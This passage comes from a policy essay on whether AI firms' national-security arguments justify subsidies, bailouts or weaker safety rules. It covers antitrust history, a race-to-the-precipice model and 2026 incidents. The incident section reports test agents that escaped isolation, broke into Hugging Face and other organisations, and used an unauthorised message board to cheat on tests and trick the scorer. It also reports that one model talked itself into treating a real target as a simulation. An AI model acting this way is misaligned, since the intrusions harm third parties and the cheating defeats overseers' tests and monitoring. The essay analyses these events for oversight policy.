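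The reaction was bad enough that Friar withdrew the word within a day. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. This denial was narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI's March 2025 submission had asked for loans and guarantees to support AI infrastructure in general. David Sacks, then still at the White House, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed.

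That is a good answer if only one company fails. Gertz and Kilcrease describe an industry in which suppliers, customers and investors are often the same companies, so trouble at one could spread quickly to the rest. Investor documents project that Anthropic will become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030, and until then both depend on outside money. Chips are also poor collateral, because new ones come out every year or so and older ones lose value.

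A company can also become too important to fail if hospitals, banks and the army all depend on its model. Gertz and Kilcrease worry most about a monopoly, which could resist almost any rule because the government could not let it stop working. Nothing like that exists today. But the White House has already treated the choice of a company's chief executive as its own concern. During Huang's short absence from Nvidia, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

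The argument from rivalry makes a government rescue of a failing AI company more likely. If officials have said for years that a company's success is America's success against China, they will find it hard to let that company go bankrupt. Lenders know this and may charge less interest even without a formal guarantee. The company can then borrow more and take larger risks, and the public may have to cover the losses even though no official promised a rescue.

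## Earlier cases in which firms pleaded national security

American firms pleaded national security in policy disputes long before AI. The government granted some of these pleas and refused others, and the results give a rough idea of what can follow from each decision.

| Case | What the firm or industry wanted | Who made the security claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1949–1956 | To keep its equipment maker | Defense Department | The government settled without a breakup |
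| AT&T, 1981–1982 | An end to an antitrust suit | Defense Department | The government broke the company up |
| Qualcomm, 2019–2020 | Relief from a court order | Defense and Energy Departments | An appeals court suspended the order, then overturned the ruling behind it |
| SEMATECH, 1987 | Public money for joint research | A Pentagon advisory board | Congress paid about half the cost |
| Antitrust bills, 2021–2022 | Defeat of the bills | A trade group and former officials | Congress never passed the main bills |

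### AT&T keeps its equipment maker

In 1949 AT&T controlled most U.S. telephone service and owned Bell Laboratories, its research arm, and Western Electric, which made its equipment. Regulators based telephone rates partly on what AT&T's local companies paid for that equipment, but they couldn't get adequate information about Western Electric's costs to tell whether customers were paying too much. That January the Justice Department sued, asking the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing companies.

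AT&T first cited national defence during the Korean War. The House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) recounts that in February 1952 the company's lawyers asked the attorney general to postpone the antitrust case against it, because a trial would take key Bell Laboratories staff away from defence work. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, wrote in support a month later, using a memo from AT&T's counsel. He had not checked whether the trial would need anyone who worked on defence. The attorney general refused the request.

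AT&T did better under President Eisenhower. In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told the company's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". Soon afterwards Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's defence secretary, sent Brownell a letter urging him to settle without separating Western Electric from AT&T, for the sake of national defence. A House subcommittee later investigated the settlement and found that M. J. Kelly, the president of Bell Laboratories, had supplied the text of Wilson's letter. Kelly had just spent five months as an unpaid consultant to the Defense Department while Bell Laboratories continued to pay him.

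Brownell also asked for the opinion of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose chairman had once been counsel to AT&T's Ohio company. The FCC answered that existing regulation could provide substantial safeguards against unfair prices. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, the commissioners had cut two paragraphs from a staff lawyer's draft. The lawyer had admitted in one that the FCC didn't know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, and had hinted in the other that the agency had too few resources to use its powers.

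In January 1956 the Justice Department settled with AT&T, although every one of its lawyers on the case opposed the settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it agreed to stay out of most other businesses and to license its existing patents free of charge.

The 1992 House report is hardly neutral, since the committee was promoting a bill to restrain AT&T's successors. But *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) reports that Harold Greene, the federal judge in the later AT&T case, also cited evidence that the company had prepared Wilson's letter.

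The letter could still have been right even though AT&T ghostwrote it. AT&T was building missiles and managing Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and would soon receive a major contract for the SAGE air defence system. The Defense Department had good reason to care what happened to the company. But the letter gave Brownell AT&T's opinion under Wilson's signature, so it was not an independent check on what AT&T's lawyers had already told him.

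The free patent licences make it possible to measure part of the outcome. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. They found a lasting increase in innovation based on Bell's patents after the settlement, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version of the paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated the increase in follow-on innovation at 17 per cent and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

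The House committee's account suggests that telecommunications was the exception because AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric. A new company could use Bell's patents to design a better telephone switch, but it had hardly anyone to sell it to. If that explanation is right, the country lost some innovation in telephones by granting AT&T's plea, while the patent licences that AT&T gave in return produced innovation elsewhere. Nobody can observe whether three separate equipment makers would have served the military worse.

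### The breakup that the Pentagon opposed

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of shutting competitors out of telephone service and equipment. In February 1981 Caspar Weinberger, the new defence secretary, wrote to the attorney general to oppose any breakup that would disrupt the network. He later told a Senate committee that he had urged the Justice Department to drop the suit.

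Weinberger worried about breaking up AT&T because the military relied on its network to control strategic weapons, and one company planned, ran and repaired that network from end to end. In June 1981 the Pentagon warned that separate companies would have much less reason to plan together, and that this would have a "lethal long-term effect" on the country's ability to rely on the network. According to Bolling, Pentagon staff wrote this assessment with help from AT&T and other companies, and AT&T's lawyers then presented it in court as evidence.

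William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused to drop the case and said he would litigate it "to the eyeballs". In January 1982 he and AT&T agreed that the company would give up its 22 local telephone companies but keep its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The settlement also lifted the 1956 limits on AT&T's business, so it could enter the computer market.

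The Pentagon reluctantly accepted the settlement but asked for protections. The settlement already required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national emergencies. The Pentagon wanted to know what resources this body would have, who would pay for it, and whether it could instruct the companies. Judge Greene, who had to approve the settlement, called these concerns legitimate and said he would review them when AT&T submitted its reorganisation plan. The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984.

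The predicted lethal effect has not appeared in the public record since. Bolling, an Army communications officer, thought the breakup endangered military communications, but even he suggested that a competitive market might eventually improve them.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that US patenting related to telecommunications rose by 19 per cent after the breakup, driven by companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successors took out fewer patents but produced no fewer top inventions. It is hard to be sure how much of the increase in patenting the breakup caused, because the FCC was opening the market in other ways at the same time and computers were improving quickly. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer warn that the costs of a breakup can be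 enormous and that it makes sense only if nothing cheaper would bring the same benefits.

Western Electric's later history gives the Pentagon's side some support. Its successor, Lucent, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and the United States no longer has a maker of complete mobile networks comparable to Huawei, Ericsson or Nokia. An undivided AT&T might have kept one going. But the breakup is at most one of several causes. The 1982 settlement left Western Electric with AT&T, which chose to spin Lucent off in 1996, and Lucent then suffered badly when the telecommunications boom ended.

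### Qualcomm and 5G

The San Diego company Qualcomm designs modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that phone makers need. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Qualcomm for refusing to supply chips to phone makers that had not licensed its patents, and for refusing to license those patents to competing chip makers. Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019 and ordered Qualcomm to renegotiate its licences and to license its competitors.

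Qualcomm asked an appeals court to suspend the order. The Justice Department took Qualcomm's side against the FTC and submitted statements from Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, and Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer. The government argued that the order would reduce the income that paid for Qualcomm's research, and so allow Chinese companies such as Huawei to gain influence over 5G. It had made much the same argument in 2018, when President Trump blocked Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm.

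The appeals court suspended the main parts of the order in August 2019, noting that the government was divided. A year later it overturned Koh's ruling. It relied on antitrust law rather than national security, holding that Qualcomm had no duty to license its competitors and that the FTC had not proved harm to competition.

Nobody therefore found out whether the order would have helped China. The doubtful part of the government's argument is its assumption that Qualcomm's income made America stronger in 5G. Qualcomm might have spent less on research if it had earned less from licences, but its competitors might have spent more. Intel, another large American company, stopped making 5G phone modems in 2019 and told the appeals court that Qualcomm's conduct had helped to drive it out of the market. Officials who wanted American leadership in 5G had to consider Intel's research as well as Qualcomm's.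 Huawei's own phone chips fell behind soon afterwards because American export controls cut the company off from factories in Taiwan, not because of the outcome of this case.

### SEMATECH

Japanese companies took over much of the memory chip market in the 1980s, and by 1986 Japan had overtaken the United States in total chip sales. American chip makers asked Washington to help pay for joint research on manufacturing. In February 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave them a security argument by warning that American weapons depended on advanced chips, which the country might soon have to buy abroad.

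Congress agreed to give SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 chip companies based in Austin, Texas, about $100 million a year through the Pentagon, and the companies matched the money. The members were reluctant to share their production secrets, so SEMATECH turned to helping the American companies that made their equipment. By 1993 the United States again had the largest share of world chip sales. The next year SEMATECH's board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996.

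Economists disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed to the recovery, which had other possible causes. A 1986 trade agreement had restrained Japanese sales of cheap chips, South Korean companies were taking memory sales from Japan, and Intel had moved into processors, where it led the world. In a 1996 study, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies and estimated that membership reduced a company's own research spending by about 9 per cent.

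SEMATECH's members may have stopped duplicating one another's experiments, which would be a gain. But if the consortium saved them so much, they had reason to pay for it themselves, and the subsidy may have funded little additional research. The help for equipment makers didn't always work either. SEMATECH tried to save GCA, an American maker of lithography machines, but the company closed in 1993.

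SEMATECH's members, however, had to put in about a dollar for every public dollar, so they had a reason to ask only for research they thought worthwhile. Most of OpenAI's requests have no matching requirement, and a company that asks for a loan guarantee or protection from lawsuits has no such reason to hold back.

### National champions

A national champion is a firm that a state favours because it treats the firm's success as the country's. Governments have tried to create such firms many times, with mixed results. Britain arranged the merger that formed the computer maker ICL in 1968, hoping it could compete with IBM. ICL needed government help again in 1981, and the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of it in 1990. Airbus, which several European governments supported from 1970, now delivers more airliners than Boeing. But Airbus added a competitor to a market that American companies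 had dominated, so its success is not evidence for protecting a company that already leads.

Broader studies suggest that competition at home usually helps. *Competing at Home to Win Abroad* (2001), by Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter, found that Japanese industries with fiercer domestic competition did better in world markets. Philippe Aghion, one of the economists behind the French study of regulation, and his colleagues examined data on Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. They found that subsidies raised productivity more in competitive industries, and when the government spread them across many companies rather than a few.

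These findings apply reasonably well to AI, because the United States has several frontier AI firms and much of their speed comes from trying to beat one another. But if training a leading model becomes so expensive that only one or two companies can afford it, splitting the money among ten could leave the country with ten mediocre models.

### The China argument against antitrust bills

In April 2018, Facebook was already preparing to cite competition with China as an argument against breaking it up. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute traces how the argument then spread. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people who worried about the power of American technology companies should remember that China would not break up its own.

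By 2021 Congress was considering several bills aimed at the largest technology platforms. One would have stopped them from favouring their own products, and others would have restricted their acquisitions or made them share data with competitors. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate for preemption, published a paper on the bills' dangers to national security. It argued that the bills would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals, and might let foreign organisations obtain American data.

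Twelve former security officials made a similar case in a letter that September. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to the big technology companies. Like Wilson's letter in 1953, theirs had appeared to come from people with no stake in the outcome.

The Biden administration rejected the general argument in its July 2021 order on competition, arguing that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Committees in both chambers approved versions of the main bill, but neither chamber held a floor vote on it before the Congress ended in January 2023. The companies had lobbied hard, and some senators had other objections, such as the bill's effect on the moderation of harmful content, so it is impossible to say how much the China argument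 mattered.

CCIA's concern about data was reasonable, since a duty to share data can help a hostile government if the law doesn't control who receives the data. But Congress could have addressed it by excluding certain foreign companies. CCIA's broader claim, that limits on the largest companies would help China, is harder to accept, because China was restraining its own largest companies at the time, including by fining Alibaba about $2.8 billion in April 2021. Alibaba still later developed the Qwen models, although the wider crackdown scared off investors and may have held other Chinese companies back.

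### How far the cases apply to AI

These few cases can't show how often such pleas are justified. All of them involved companies or industries large enough to win the support of security officials, and in the Qualcomm and antitrust bill cases the disputed measure never took lasting effect. The SEMATECH study measured companies' research spending, not their inventions. The studies of the two AT&T settlements did measure invention, but AT&T was not racing anyone, since the Soviet Union had no telephone company that could take its customers while it reorganised.

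A frontier AI firm does have foreign competitors close behind it. AT&T took nearly two years to carry out its breakup after the settlement, and a similar breakup of OpenAI or Google could take longer than the roughly seven months by which American models lead. Officials should take the risk of losing that lead seriously before they break up a leading laboratory. The risk is a much weaker argument against state safety laws, which don't break up the companies.

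The origin of the security claims is more relevant to AI than the patent figures. When the Pentagon supports a company's request, other government officials should find out who drafted the letter and what the Pentagon checked for itself. Lovett could have asked Bell Laboratories which engineers the trial would require.

Even an honest security agency has its own interests. In 1982 the Pentagon complained that breaking up AT&T would force the government to spend more money and hire more people to do work the company had done for it. The Pentagon would bear those costs, while most of the benefits of competition would go to telephone customers. The Pentagon was a good judge of its own communications needs, but not of whether the breakup would benefit the country.

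## Whether safety must be traded for speed

The United States could lose its lead if it broke up a leading laboratory, but most safety rules require much less of a company. Firms still argue that such rules slow them down. According to Premise 5, the speed a country gains by dropping these rules is worth more than the safety it loses.

The argument for trading safety for speed is that precautions take time. Engineers who spend a month looking for dangerous behaviour in a finished model are not improving the next one. If Chinese laboratories do less of this work than American ones, they catch up, even if they aren't reckless. China might then build the most powerful systems first and decide which safeguards everyone else has to live with, in which case American caution would have made the world more dangerous.

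Dario Amodei has made a version of this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that in 2023 he warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years. He also said pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who don't share American values.

Precautions can slow a company down. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training and moved staff to security work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says these steps came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It is less clear how often precautions cause delays this large, and whether such delays make the country less safe.

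### A model of a race to build AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
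3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race. Every bit of safety therefore costs a team an equal amount of speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

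When µ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by taking more risk, but when µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that this rarely changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and its AI always works, so each team's expected payoff is 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent. Its AI then works only 90 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54.

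The other team has the same reason to cut safety, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. Each then expects a payoff of 0.25, and a team that cut further to 0.4 would expect only 0.24. Disaster happens half the time, and each team expects half the payoff it would have had if both had stayed safe.

Less enmity between the teams can remove the incentive to cut safety. At an enmity of *e* = 0.5, losing to a safe rival is still worth 0.5, so each team has an expected payoff of 0.75 when both are completely safe. A team that cut its own safety to 0.9 would lower its expected payoff to about 0.74, so neither team does so.

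The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by making its own AI more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take that risk, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

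Risk also rises when teams know more about capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak knows it must take risks to win. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, because if it were any safer, the second team could overtake it by cutting nearly all its own precautions. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. Laboratories now publish test scores with almost every release, which puts today's race closer to the case where teams know one another's capabilities.

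This last case gives some support to the argument that the United States should get further ahead so that it has room to slow down. A team that leads by 0.8 can keep a safety level of 0.8. But teams in the model get their capability by chance, not by skimping on safety. A company that drops precautions to extend its lead takes the risk that the lead was supposed to help it avoid.

The teams can also be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which race one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium. American firms don't need a treaty for that, because Congress can set the same minimum safety standard for all of them.

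### What happens when only one side is careful

The model can also be used to test the fear that a careful country will lose to a careless one. Armstrong and colleagues have the teams choose at the same time. Suppose instead that one of two teams publicly commits to complete safety and the other then chooses, again with full enmity and no knowledge of either team's capability.

The second team's best response is to raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, since it no longer has to take as much risk to win. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The risk of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent.

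If the second team ignores the commitment and stays at 0.5, the careful team does much worse. It wins one race in eight, and the risk of disaster is still 44 per cent. The fear is therefore reasonable if Chinese laboratories would take the same risks whatever the Americans did, but much less so if they cut corners partly because they expect American laboratories to do the same.

These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences in enmity between teams, uncertain information and the gradual course of a real race. Three other simplifications matter more for policy: the loser can't steal or copy the winner's AI, no government can set a minimum level of safety, and safety always costs speed. The firms need to show that this last assumption is true, and the model can't be evidence for it because it only works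 out what follows if the assumption holds.

### Safety as part of national security

Some safety measures protect the American lead, most clearly the guarding of model weights. A rival that steals the weights has the model itself, while distillation copies only some of its skills. If a Chinese laboratory stole a new American model on the day its training ended, and had enough chips to run it, the seven-month lead would disappear for that model. The laboratory could also remove the model's safeguards.

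Companies have already failed to keep such secrets. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* mentions a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of its AI development, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model weights the same year. Neither case shows a foreign government stealing a frontier model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models first among the areas where the company needs to improve quickly.

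Unsafe models can also fail the soldiers who use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading AI systems, and warns that officials who overlook such weaknesses may rely on AI too much in a crisis. A Stanford policy brief cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes language models that escalated simulated conflicts, in some cases choosing a full nuclear attack as a way to de-escalate. These simulations don't show what would happen in a real command centre, where officers can overrule the machine. But they are a good reason to test military AI thoroughly, even if the army then gets a slightly older model. They are less relevant to rules for consumer chatbots.

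A third claim is that accidents lead to harsher rules, so a company that skips precautions now may lose more time later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that worries about the security of advanced models had already prompted the White House to intervene. After OpenAI's July incident, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The evidence for this claim is thin, since an investigation is not yet a rule. But sudden government action, such as the June directive on Anthropic's models, can delay a company more than routine compliance does.

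### Abiri's argument against giving up regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, offers the most complete case against trading safety for speed. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he calls the trade the "Regulation Sacrifice". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The sacrifice makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, if safety rules cost enough speed to matter, and if arriving first adds more security than weak oversight takes away.
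2. Leads in AI don't last, because methods, models and researchers move between companies and countries.
3. Well-designed rules cost little speed and sometimes save time.
4. Racing without rules makes a country less secure. Abiri expects cyberattacks and misinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.
5. A country that gives up its rules therefore accepts lasting risks for a temporary gain.

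Abiri's second step relies on a public leaderboard, where the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. These percentages are weak evidence of how many months ahead the American models are. Abiri is right that no single model stays ahead for long, but American laboratories have kept the lead by replacing each model before a Chinese one overtook it.

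His evidence that rules cause little delay comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, and these companies waited 40 per cent less time for authorisation than those using the usual process. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. These examples show that a good review process is faster than a bad one, but not that it is faster than having no review, which is what some AI firms want.

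Abiri also gives the example of Baidu, a large Chinese technology company that had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed its security. The delay undermines the idea that Chinese developers work without constraint, but it also shows that a review can be slow. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models got through within weeks once the paperwork became standard. For existing American state laws, the better support for his third step is that compliance probably shortens the American lead by days at most.

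Abiri also answers the claim that slowing development would slow safety research because that research needs the newest models. He says that researchers already have full access to leading models and still can't explain or fix some of the models' failures, and that rules can leave room for research. His precedent is recombinant DNA. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California to agree on levels of containment, and then resumed. The example shows that scientists can pause dangerous work without abandoning it. But the biologists weren't afraid that a rival power would use the pause to gain a military advantage.

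The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead can be very valuable. He concedes that if a single year of superiority brought decisive security benefits, the sacrifice "might prove rational". Someone who expects AI to start rapidly improving itself can argue that a lead in the year this happens would bring such benefits. Cooperation is also a problem, because although the United States and China might both be better off with strict rules, Washington can be sure only of its own. The ban on chemical weapons, a treaty Abiri cites as a success, binds many countries at once, unlike rules that Washington adopts alone.

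This reply is serious when a measure would cause many months of delay, but much weaker when the delay is a matter of days. If losing the lead were exactly as bad as a major AI accident, a rule that raised the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point would be worth having as long as it lowered the chance of an accident by more than one point. If losing the lead were ten times as bad, the rule would have to lower the chance of an accident by more than ten points. But even then, a rule that hardly affects the lead can be worth having for a small gain in safety.

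The reply also assumes that the first country to build powerful AI can control it. Abiri argues that nobody may be able to recall or repair a powerful AI that has escaped control. If he is right, the decisive year is the worst time to skip precautions.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests.

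The largest known case is OpenAI's. In July the company was testing how well several models could attack software. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out. They entered OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

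*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board, which they used to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, some agents refused to take part, and the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

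OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the security team responded to an outage and rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. The tests then resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

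Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026). The three models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. A congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office says the first incident took place in April and nobody noticed it for about three months. The letter also quotes Anthropic's finding that one model, Mythos 5, correctly recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

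Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. It also describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

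### What the break-ins show about leaving safety to firms

The incidents are good evidence that a leading firm can have a safeguard and fail to use it where it is needed. OpenAI estimated that the protections on its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this kind of test. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI made both estimates afterwards, knowing what to look for. But its customers were using models with protections that the company had switched off or never installed in its own tests, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result.

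The firms' own checks before release were not enough either. Anthropic admits that its audits "did not warn us" that its models could behave this badly. It discovered an April break-in only because a competitor's failure prompted it to investigate.

It is harder to say whether competition was to blame. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they reduced the safeguards on purpose, to measure what their models could do. A lab with no competitors might do the same. The decision to continue after the June alarm could equally have come from haste or from a failure to understand what the alarm meant.

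The outside investigation by METR and Redwood can't establish whether commercial pressure affected OpenAI's decisions. The two groups took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent records. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the planned repairs. To find out whether commercial pressure played a role, officials would need access to the company's staff and internal messages from May and June.

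The incidents also don't show that any safety rule would have helped. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a government review of models before public release would have missed it. California's requirement to assess the risks of internal use is more relevant, but a written assessment would have stopped the agents only if it had led OpenAI to monitor them. The incidents provide no evidence about whether Chinese laboratories are more careful.

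Both companies did slow down afterwards, although their Chinese competitors had not. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. So competition with China doesn't always prevent a firm from putting safety first, but these firms did so after the damage. OpenAI would probably have lost less time if it had extended its existing monitoring to the tests in May.

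### Which safety measures cost time

Different safety measures have very different effects on the lead. The estimates below are rough and assume that the government runs each measure competently.

| Measure | Cost in time | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Some friction in daily research | Protects it against theft |
| Monitoring agents in tests and training | Little time, but more computing power | Protects it by catching break-ins early |
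| Reporting incidents | Hours or days of staff time | Almost none, or a small gain |
| Publishing a safety framework | Days of staff time | Almost none |
| Investigating an incident | Weeks or months, mostly alongside other work | Small, unless training stops |
| Review before release, up to 30 days | Up to a month | Shortens the public lead by up to a month |
| Review lasting many months | Months, and possibly a growing queue | May shorten it a lot |
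| Pausing training | The length of the pause | Shortens it, unless China slows down too |

Securing model weights is the easiest measure to justify by the firms' own reasoning, because anyone who thinks the lead over China is vital should want to stop China from stealing them. Security does slow researchers down when they need permission to access a model or can't connect their tools to the internet. But the present level of protection is probably too low. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters while trying to cheat on a test, and a foreign intelligence service would have more patience and a clearer purpose.

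Reporting incidents takes few resources, and one company's report can show others where to look, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic. But a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, so a reporting duty would uncover more if companies also had to search their test records regularly. Companies could report to the government in confidence when publishing the details would help attackers.

The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full independent investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Most engineers can keep working in the meantime. The US lead over China would shrink only if the company had to stop training until the investigators finished, and stopping may be the right decision when nobody knows why a model behaved dangerously.

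The firms' argument is strongest against a long review or a pause. A pause sets a laboratory back more than a review of the same length, because it delays internal use of the next model as well as its public release. If a three-month pause delayed Chinese laboratories by half as long, because they had fewer American releases to learn from, the United States would lose a month and a half of its lead in both released and internal models.

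That delay might be justified to fix a model that attacks other companies' computers, but not to repeat tests that the company has already done well. The United States would lose none of its lead if Chinese laboratories paused for the same length of time, but the US government would need a way to check that they had.

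## Who bears the costs and who should decide

Under premise 5, officials should weigh other costs besides those to safety. Granting a firm's policy request can also take money, quiet or legal protection from people who have no dealings with the firm.

### Two meanings of the public interest

A policy can serve the public interest in two senses. It has a net benefit if it does more good than harm in total across everyone. It is a fair decision if the people it affects could make their case and the officials who chose it are accountable to voters.

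A request can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Take OpenAI's proposal to waive environmental review in special economic zones. Suppose a data centre in such a zone brings $200 million in benefits and costs 2,000 nearby households $30,000 each in noise, dirty air and lower house prices. The households lose $60 million, so the country is $140 million better off. But if officials use the waiver to approve the project without hearing from those households, the decision isn't fair. Conversely, a state legislature could hold long hearings and then vote openly for a tax break that costs twice what it brings in.

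Adding up benefits and harms doesn't show who bears the harms. In the example, the gain is large enough to compensate every household in full, but nobody is required to do so. A fair procedure can still produce a bad policy, but it gives the people who lose a way to reverse that policy.

AI companies have accepted both ideas in general terms. In December 2026 King Charles launched principles that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped write. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they call for sharing the benefits and burdens of AI fairly. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said at the launch that deep questions about AI "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles are not binding, and their drafters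 did not intend them as a basis for regulation.

### Who pays when government grants a request

Electricity bills are the easiest cost to measure. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks, and customers cover the cost. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that data centres added $23.1 billion to the cost of three auctions covering June 2025 to May 2028. That is nearly half of the total and about $115 a year for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. The estimate includes planned data centres, and many of the existing ones run ordinary cloud services rather than frontier AI.

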